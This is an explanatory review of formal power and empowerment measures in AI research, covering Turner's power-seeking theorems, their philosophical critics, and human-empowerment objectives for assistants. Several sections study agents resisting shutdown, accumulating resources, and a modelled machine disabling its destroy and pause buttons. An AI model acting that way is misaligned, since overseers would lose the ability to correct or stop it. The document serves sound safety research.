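To extend this to other environments, Turner and colleagues describe everything an agent can do from state s as a set F(s). Each policy contributes one record, which lists how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). The copy can leave out records that are not the single best choice for any reward function. In the example, swapping A with B and x with a turns the only record in F(A) into one of the records in F(B).

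One of their results states that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every γ

POWER(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′)

The statement POWER(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′) compares two states across all the versions of a reward distribution that result from reshuffling which state gets which reward. It means that, for any starting distribution, at least as many of these versions give s the higher POWER as give it to s′.

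A companion theorem compares two actions, a and a′. Suppose the agent's options after a contain a copy of its options after a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ in most cases, with "most" defined as before.

Few environments have such exact symmetries, but the theorem that Turner and colleagues call their main result applies more widely. It concerns agents that maximise average reward, so only the places where they can remain for ever matter. If one set of such places contains a copy of another, and none of the agent's other long-run options shares a state with either, then ending up in the first set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the second, in the same sense of "most" as before. A shutdown state is one such place among many, so most reshufflings of the rewards put a higher reward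 somewhere else. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other end states open. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore make it optimal not to die at once, although most of them are unrelated to the usual score.

Optimal policies do not necessarily tend to seek POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and the other to a state with 0.67, yet with random rewards the first action is optimal only a third of the time. These values arise, for instance, if three rooms stand in a row and the agent can enter the first or go straight to the second. It can stay in any room or move on to the next. Entering the first room keeps all three available, but it delays the agent unless that room is the best of the three.

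Keeping options open is often harmless. For example, most reward functions make it optimal not to smash a vase at once, since a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. More worryingly, Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximising average reward would generally stop their designers from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, which goes beyond the theorems because these do not cover other agents. They say that they do not yet understand when policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI system would seek power.

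In his dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. He also estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

### Turner's case against empowerment

Turner and colleagues explained why they did not use empowerment as their measure, in a comparison that appears in both the paper and the dissertation. One of their objections is that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon, whereas the model of the agent already includes a discount that determines how much later steps count.

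The result can also depend on the horizon. Suppose an agent in the middle of three cells must step to the left or right cell, and must then step back. After an odd number of steps it can be in either of two cells, so E is 1 bit. After an even number it is always in the middle, so E is zero. E keeps alternating as the horizon grows, whereas POWER, with uniformly random rewards, approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

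The other objection uses a pair of worlds with the same empowerment. In the simplest version, an agent enters a left or a right room, then leaves by one of two exits, where it stays. In one world each room has only its own exit, so the choice of room determines the exit. In the other, both exits are open from both rooms. In both worlds the agent can be in either of two rooms after one step and at either of two exits from the second step on, so E is 1 bit at every horizon.

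But the agent has more control in the world with open exits. If the left room and the right exit each have a reward of 1, the agent can collect both in that world but has to choose between them in the other. With uniformly random rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.67 in the world with open exits and 0.62 in the other.

Turner concedes that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by using the channel from the agent's actions to the whole sequence of states instead of only the last state. The closed-loop definition that Abel and colleagues later took from Capdepuy fixes the fault in this way, by adding up the information that the actions contribute to each observation. In the world with open exits, each of the two choices contributes 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. In the other world, the exit adds nothing once the room is known, so the total is 1 bit.

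It does so because it counts every observation. Closed-loop control alone is not enough. The options of Gregor and colleagues are also closed-loop, but their score depends only on where an option ends. Both worlds have two end points, so an agent in either could score at most 1 bit. The Capdepuy definition does not remove the horizon, however. In the world of three cells, the total rises by 1 bit every second step and grows without limit, so comparing places still requires a cut-off or an average per step.

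Turner prefers POWER because it is built from optimal values, which suit Markov decision processes. However, the user has to supply a distribution of reward functions, which empowerment does not need. POWER also ignores limits on what an agent can sense, because the agent in the model sees everything. The Hertfordshire researchers had made sensing half of their definition of empowerment.

Another problem, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge, is that POWER includes things an agent could do only by luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but does not have the power to win. They therefore define a version that depends on the best policies an agent knows. In their example, there are five end states, but the agent could reach two of them only by choosing one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniformly random rewards, its POWER is 0.5 while it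 acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 0.83 if it can reach all five. In 2016, Gregor and colleagues had similarly changed empowerment to count only the outcomes an agent could learn to produce.

POWER resembles empowerment but was developed mostly independently of it. Turner and colleagues cite the review of empowerment by Salge, Glackin and Polani and treat empowerment as a rival measure. They also cite the dungeon companion, the replacement for Asimov's laws and *AvE* as evidence that reducing people's empowerment is harmful and raising it is helpful. But they took their concept of power from philosophy and their mathematics from work on value functions. They don't cite either of the 2005 papers or the 2008 study by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, which came close to the idea of POWER by linking high empowerment to reaching randomly chosen goals.

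### Agents that are not optimal

The theorems' most obvious weakness is that they assume optimal policies. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and nobody can compute an optimal policy for a task of realistic size. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the decision-maker is retargetable. This means that changing its goal can change its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

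Suppose the agent at the fork goes in the better direction only 80% of the time. If x has the highest reward, it probably goes left, and if x and a swap rewards, it probably goes right. The swapping argument therefore still applies, though it would not apply to an agent that goes left whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli show that many kinds of decision-making are retargetable, and they use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to reason about learned behaviour. In the dissertation, Turner argues that useful training methods are often retargetable, which is plausible because engineers want to be able to change what a system does by changing what they reward.

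The 2022 theorem also covers cases with several swaps. At the fork, swapping the reward of x with that of a, b or c gives each assignment that favours the left three counterparts that favour the right. With n such swaps, at least n assignments favour the larger set of options for every one that favours the smaller, a share of at least n/(n + 1). Here that share is three quarters, which matches the count of 18 out of 24.

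Krakovna and Kramar (2023) point out in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that even a retargetable agent does not get its goal from a random reshuffling, because designers choose the rewards and training shapes what the agent learns. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun an agent received rewards for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

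Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. Training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping rewards between these states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. In their proof, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to.

Suppose shutdown carries a one-time reward of 5, and staying in some other state carries 0.4 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 50 and shutdown 0.4, so the agent stays. If this swap works for n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 90% for n = 9, and as γ approaches 1, n grows to include every state to which the agent can keep returning.

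The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that no reward is negative, and that the new situation leads to none of the states seen in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications for later work to relax. The random choice is the hardest to accept, and their own example is evidence against it, since the CoinRun agent followed a simple rule that had worked before rather than acting as if unfamiliar screens had arbitrary rewards. A trained agent might likewise extend a habit of accepting correction, or of overcoming obstacles, to new situations. Which habit it would learn depends on the training and cannot be determined by counting compatible goals.

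Turner's own view also shifted. Krakovna and Kramar cite a 2022 essay of his for the point that a trained agent may never learn to optimise its reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He still worried about people turning such models into agents and giving them large projects, about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and about misuse by states. He has also written that it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all, and that his work was much less useful because he ignored a colleague who told him so. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting, for example about goals that an agent represents internally.

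### What follows from a count of goals

Philosophers have focused on whether the theorems support predictions about how AI will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for an AI catastrophe need the third claim, and he thinks the theorems provide little support for it.

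Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without trying to wipe out all its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They think exactly how strong convergence arguments are is still under investigation.

Thorstad has three objections to the theorems themselves. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), listed five. He argues that the results on shutdown suggest that an agent with harmful aims would resist being switched off, but not that it would have such aims. He also argues that POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that ability to save whales.

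His second objection imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that going there tends to be optimal. If the agent only counts sheep in Dreamland, the designers seem to have solved the shutdown problem by relabelling shutdown.

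A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then the danger would be easy to remove. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are equally worthless. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but notes that accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer indicates what an agent would want.

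The objection is strong. If Dreamland has 1,000 states in which the agent can stay, and rewards are independent and random, its POWER is 0.999. A single shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5, although the agent is equally shut away in both. Turner had rejected empowerment as a safety penalty because it depends on how a designer divides behaviour into actions, but POWER and the theorems depend similarly on how a modeller divides the world into states.

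The third objection is that reshuffled goals do not explain what an agent does. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this does not mean that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of an AI system with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

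This shows that the count is not a probability, but not that training will produce good values. Thorstad defends the latter claim mainly by pointing to how well language models understand morality. For example, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a long task with little supervision.

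Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, used decision theory to test the claim. He assumed that an agent's basic desires are chosen at random and asked which choices would then be rational. He found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires unchanged. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to preserve options, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. But Gallow argues that disempowering people may not preserve options, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. In his view, random desires alone make an agent no more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. A possible reply is that survival and resources matter for what they make possible later, so a fair test of the claim needs a model that includes later choices and the means of making them.

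Other philosophers question steps that the theorems take for granted. Bostrom's list includes goal preservation, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means to "promote" a goal, and rejects two existing answers as a basis for dangerous convergence. Turner and colleagues' model implies that an action promotes a goal if it raises the value the agent can obtain, but this answer still assumes that the agent will act optimally afterwards.

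*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence claim, using a formal account of power close to that of Turner and colleagues. It argues that the claim has some truth but limited use for prediction, because options often cannot be ranked by power. Someone choosing between money and influential friends, for example, cannot say which gives more power without knowing what the power is for. The ranking becomes clearer when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since complete control serves almost any goal at least as well as anything less. On this account, convergence predicts little about the everyday choices of AI systems and more about the rare situations in which one could take control of everything.

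*The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint from September, does not use a distribution of goals, so it avoids Gallow's objection that the results depend on how one picks the goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. The preprint acknowledges that this gives the incentive's direction but not its strength, and so does not predict what the agent will do. An agent with a slight reason to avoid being overridden may still accept it if it has a stronger reason to cooperate.

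## Human empowerment as a goal for AI systems, from 2022

Du and colleagues had used a person's empowerment as a bonus for a helper in small games. Jacob Cannell, who blogs on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, went much further. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he proposed human empowerment as nearly the whole goal of a highly capable AI system. The essay concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Human values are hard for a system to learn because they are complicated, change over time and differ between people. Cannell thought a safe system could do without a detailed model of them because it "simply needs to empower us."

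### Cannell's proposal and the replies

Cannell built on the Hertfordshire papers of 2005 and on Omohundro's account of AI drives, which he saw as the same principle. Evolution selects for offspring, but a person reproduces only after about 10¹¹ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, which is too far ahead for any brain to plan. He argued that evolution therefore gave people drives that approximate empowerment, such as curiosity and the wish for status, because empowerment helps with almost any distant goal. By the same reasoning, a machine that gives people health, knowledge and wealth helps them achieve their later goals without having to predict them.

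He also argued that such a machine should be about as easy to build as a dangerous one. A selfish system would predict possible futures, find itself in them and steer towards those where it has the most empowerment. An altruistic system would do the same calculation for people, so a technical obstacle to one would usually be an obstacle to the other. The altruistic system would have more to work out, though, because it must identify who counts as a person and what each of them can do, whereas a selfish system can already identify its own actions. Cannell acknowledged that both systems would start by gathering knowledge and resources, so nobody could tell from their early behaviour which kind they had built. He suggested testing them in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings.

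An early experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques encouraged him. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), their helper increased the number of states that another agent could reach. The helper opened a door for that agent and, if it looked far enough ahead, moved out of a tunnel so that the agent could collect a reward at the end. With a shorter horizon, the helper blocked the tunnel because the agent would have had fewer options inside, and this kept the agent from the reward.

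In the comments on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner's main objection was that an AI system that only maximizes a person's power has a reason to stop them from using it. Suppose a person has savings that could pay for any one of eight projects. While they keep the money, they have eight options, or 3 bits of empowerment (E). Once they pay for a project, E falls to zero. They should spend the money at some point, whichever project they want, but E stays higher if they never do. Steiner also feared that the system would have an incentive to turn people into creatures who want nothing but power. He compared this to rivers that all reach the same ocean, where the water no longer shows where it came from.

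Cannell replied that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value, and that a system could learn the short-term part from them directly. This is why the title includes "almost". For the long term, he still claimed that planning for empowerment and planning for a person's true values lead to the same path in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, where later rewards count almost as much as present ones. No theorem establishes this, and a very patient saver who never spends anything still gets none of the eight projects. The results of Turner and colleagues compare how many goals favour one set of options over another, which doesn't imply that the best plans for different goals coincide.

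Another commenter brought up Lunar Lander, where too much weight on the player's empowerment had made the copilot hover instead of landing. Cannell answered that the game is too short to be a good test. If the craft had limited fuel and its crew had years of work to do on the ground, the empowering plan would be to land. This answer works for landing, because a safe landing leads to further options, but it works poorly for choices that people make for their own sake. The commenter also pointed out that someone has to choose the horizon. The system hovers if the horizon is too short and hoards if it is too long.

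The hardest case came from a commenter called JenniferRM, who asked what the system would do if she decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell agreed that a system working only for her empowerment would not want her to give up. He thought any successfully aligned system would prevent suicide, because most suicidal people would rather end their suffering than their lives. Other commenters disagreed, and one noted that euthanasia is legal in several countries. JenniferRM's more general point was that the proposal had failed if she had to overpower the system or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want.

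One objection applies even over short horizons and to people with ordinary wishes. A helper could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action would have a distinct and enormous effect, so the channel capacity would be very high. But the person could not bring about anything they wanted, because they could not tell which action would lead to which outcome.

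### Learning to help from the effects of people's actions

Cannell's essay had no experiments of its own. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, took up the more practical problem that existing estimates of human empowerment worked only in small worlds. The researchers, from Berkeley and Princeton, changed the quantity as well as the way of computing it. They start from the mutual information between a person's present action a and a future state s⁺, given the present state s:

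I(a; s⁺ | s)

The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The helper then maximises the discounted total over the whole interaction:

effective empowerment = mean[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Because of the sum, a helper can accept a poor situation now to reach a better one later. However, the formula has no maximum over the person's possible behaviour, so it measures the influence people have while acting as they usually do, whereas E measures the influence they could have. Myers and colleagues left out the maximum because a helper can observe only how people behave, not how more capable versions of them might.

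To estimate the quantity, they train neural networks on a matching task. The first network turns a state and the actions of both the person and the helper into a list of numbers. The second does the same without the person's action, and the third does it for a future state. Training raises the match between each situation and the future that followed it, and lowers the match with futures from other episodes. After enough training, the difference between the first two networks' matches with the actual future approximates

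log [ p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺ | s) ]

and this is the helper's reward. If a person's push makes a future four times as likely as it would have been on average, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a box in the way makes the push useless, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, so the helper has a reason to move the box.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the reward a person obtains. They assume that the person imperfectly follows a reward function drawn uniformly from a large set, and that every state is reachable. For a discount close enough to 1, the square root of the effective empowerment is then at most a constant times the average reward the person obtains, so high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward. As with POWER, the average covers many possible goals, so the result gives no guarantee to someone with an unusual goal.

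They first tested the method in the grid world of Du and colleagues, where a helper moves blocks for a simulated person. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' variance proxy but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, while the proxy did worse than a helper that moved at random. The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's role. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

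| Kitchen | New method | Infers the person's reward | Variance proxy | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the best score in every kitchen. The most informative comparison is with the random helper, which it outscored by 21% to 40%. Beating reward inference is weak evidence, because reward inference did only slightly better than random actions in one kitchen and much worse in another. In Coordination Ring, the new method's helper learned to wait until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead because this made the person's choice of pot matter more.

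No real people took part. The method also requires the helper to see the person's actions. Myers and colleagues warn that it could go wrong if a helper can restrict its own observations. They add that having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, and nobody wants a helper that discourages them from having children for this reason. Anyone can also reverse the sign of the objective and train a system to reduce a political opponent's influence.

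### Language models

Some of the same researchers then applied the idea to programming assistants, which suggest the next lines of code while a person types. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training an assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. The method needs only existing text. At each point in a program, a language model estimates how predictable the next stretch is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch that stays predictable enough.

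In this work, empowerment means that the person's own keystrokes should carry information about how the program turns out. Opening a file and looping over its lines carries little, because almost any programmer would do it the same way. Choosing which lines to keep carries more, so the assistant leaves that to the person. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and participants accepted a larger share of them.

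The study is small, but it is one of the few tests of human empowerment with real users outside a game or simulator. Its measure is further from channel capacity than any earlier measure. Text that a model can easily predict can still be important. For example, a common but insecure way of storing passwords is very predictable, so an assistant trained like this would probably write it without leaving the decision to the programmer.

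*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the measure to the AI agents themselves. Benchmarks for these agents need people to invent tasks and check the answers. Song and colleagues instead use records of an agent's behavior to estimate the mutual information between its actions and the later states of its environment. In language games and web browsing, these estimates correlated strongly with average success on tasks.

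This is also effective empowerment, but the machine's instead of the user's. A programming assistant is trained to give its user high empowerment, whereas high empowerment in an agent with access to a company's systems may be a warning. Amodei and colleagues had in mind using it as a warning in 2016. Their objection that bits don't reflect the size of an effect still holds, so the correlation supports reading the estimate as a measure of general competence, not of danger.

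### Harm to a bystander

A helper that raises one person's empowerment can lower someone else's, much as one pendulum held another down in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work. The assistant can do this without intending any harm, because its objective doesn't account for the flexibility the others lose.

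Yang and colleagues' test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, are 5 × 5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves to a new cell when they reach it. Boxes block the user in at the start, so the user needs help. Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment by trying each possible first move, letting everyone move at random until the third step, and measuring how much the person's final position depends on that first move. They count an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode, is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

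They trained assistants with four sets of abilities on 100 random layouts each. One version maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
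| Pushes and pulls boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. In the last row, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. When it worked towards the user's goal, it froze the bystander constantly, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its better record therefore depends on a detail of the estimate and is not evidence that it took the bystander into account.

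The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it never helped the user.

The third case shows how much the result depends on the baseline. The baseline assistant acts at random and moves the box sooner or later, so an assistant that never moves it counts as disempowering the bystander. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. Researchers studying side effects had already had the same difficulty defining what it means to do nothing. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how the two objectives differ on the same layouts than of how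 often real assistants would harm bystanders.

The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts where a person has to fetch a key before entering the goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what every one of them can do.

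### From one assistant to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the concern from one assistant to a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence even without an AI system that seeks power, which most arguments about losing control of AI, including those of Omohundro and Bostrom, describe. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, taxes, votes and attention. If AI systems can supply most of these more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to people. Each step, such as a firm automating a department, may be sensible for whoever takes it, but together the steps could lead to a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

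The argument also implies that the usual corrections would weaken. People might normally vote for a law to protect their wages, but a state that depends less on them has less reason to pass it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people have influence mainly because they are needed. Pensioners and children keep considerable protection although the economy doesn't depend on their work, which suggests that law and custom also matter. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that such protections exist in societies where most other people are still needed.

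Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" in the ordinary sense of losing control over outcomes that matter, and their argument doesn't involve channel capacity. An assistant that maximises its user's empowerment doesn't address this loss of control. If every firm and official had one, each could gain options at the expense of people who had none. To apply empowerment to a population, researchers needed a measure that takes into account what people might want and a fair way to add it up.

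### Power as the ability to attain many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed both. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection to attaining goals, and they draw on the economist Amartya Sen's view that welfare lies in what people are able to do and be. They define a goal as the set of states in which it counts as attained. The machine considers a wide range of possible goals instead of guessing which one a person has. It estimates how well the person would do with each, using a model of how people with that goal behave, including their mistakes.

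For one person and one goal g, the capability C is 1 if g already holds in state s, and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ · mean[ C(s′, g) ]

where the mean is over the next states s′ and γ is slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. A person's power combines all the goals:

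I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, four goals that each succeed half the time give log₂ 1, or 0 bits, while two goals that always succeed give 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. For instance, adding a goal that the person can never reach must not change their power, and delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations is better. The bits of two unrelated situations add up, as they do with E. But the two measures differ even in simple cases. In the noisy channel with two actions and an error rate of one in ten, E is 0.53 bits. If the goals are the two outcomes and ζ = 1, each has a C of 0.9, so I is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits.

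The next formula combines the power of everyone affected:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s))

The sum is over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is about −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that with ξ = 3, if one person loses their last bit of power, a choice between two things, no amount of power given to seven others who also had 1 bit each can make up for it. They regard this as a kind of minimal right. A simple sum, like the joint objective Yang and colleagues tried, would allow this trade.

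The machine then looks at P over all future times and all possible futures:

L(s) = −log₂ mean[ ( Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)) )^ρ ]

Here γᵣ is the machine's own discount, η makes it avoid periods when people have little power, and ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. The machine chooses actions with a high L more often but doesn't always take the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because the formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a machine that maximized L might sacrifice those aspects.

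### What such a machine would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out its behaviour in several simple cases. In the first, a machine decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. A machine maximising E would offer as many as possible. Theirs offers about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options. The person then picks the intended one about 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options they would succeed only 17% of the time, and their power would fall to 1.5 bits, even though E for the menu alone would rise to 6.6.

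In the second case, a person tells the machine to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the machine obeys at once, the discounted probability that the person gets what they wanted is 0.89 (at γ = 0.99). If the machine asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the answers disagree, this rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because of the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake, so the machine asks once. The machine also has a reason to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

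The third case is the off switch. A person has one button to pause the machine and another to destroy it, and the machine can disable either. In most settings of the model, it keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It also disables the pause button if the person is too likely to press it or would lose too much power without the machine.

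Heitzig and Potham count corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, among the benefits of their objective. This result is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the machine has more reason to stop people from pausing it the more they depend on it. Gradual disempowerment would produce such dependence. They suggest reducing dependence by having the machine assume that it might at any time start to act at random or against people, which would give it a reason to keep them able to manage without it. Salge and Polani had faced a similar conflict in their replacement for the Three Laws and had included human control of the robot as a separate quantity.

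They also warn that the machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this led them to cooperate. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Its model of the world might drift towards convenient errors, leading the machine to believe it was empowering people when it was not. The analysis is theoretical and covers toy situations, and they call for independent researchers to look for further failures.

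### A chain from attaining goals to empowerment

It remained unclear whether the older measure could stand in for the new one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig address this in a preprint dated November 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The paper considers one person with one of N equally likely goals, and a machine that doesn't know which. It connects the two measures through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from the trajectory.

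They prove that

B ≤ I(G; trajectory) ≤ I(A → trajectory) ≤ E

The arrow marks directed information, and E here is the closed-loop version that Abel and colleagues also used.

The inequality on the right holds because E is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and the person's actual behaviour is one candidate. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. B comes from how well the person attains goals. Suppose an observer guesses that the goal was whichever one came true. The guess is right at least as often as people succeed, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts a low error rate into a minimum amount of information:

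B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here e is an upper limit on the error rate, calculated from I, and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is no lower than the error rate of blind guessing, B is zero. With two goals that each succeed 90% of the time, e is 0.1 and B is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

A machine that helps people attain their goals thus guarantees some minimum of revelation and of E. The converse doesn't hold, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of each way it fails.

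In the first, a person has four possible goals and three steps. The machine can connect the controls to the goals or to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals connected, the person can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or never reach any, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A machine maximising E therefore connects the board, and the person attains none of the goals, though they could attain any one of them with certainty if the machine connected the goals instead.

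| Machine connects | E in bits | Goal revelation in bits | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

The 2005 definition, which looks only at the final state, has the same problem as the closed-loop version. The switches can end in 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, while the goals allow five final states, or 2.32 bits. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. In real environments, people can change far more things than they care about, so a machine has many useless ways to raise E. However, the example works only if no possible goal involves the switches. The machine's choice is reasonable for someone who might one day want any arrangement of the board, so the strength of the objection depends on which goals one counts as possible.

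The second failure affects goal revelation. Suppose an interface delivers what the person wants 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a recognisable failure. With two goals, revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that asking for either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows the wiring still learns as much about the person's goal, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the chance of attaining the goal falls from 0.9 to zero, and B falls from 0.53 to zero.

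E doesn't change either, as with Salge and Polani's robot that always moves the opposite way. This is a version of the commenter's encrypting box simple enough to calculate. A person could learn to use a swapped interface by asking for the opposite of what they want, but the proof rules this out by holding their behaviour fixed. That defence works for two buttons but not for the encrypting box, whose mapping nobody could learn, and E doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

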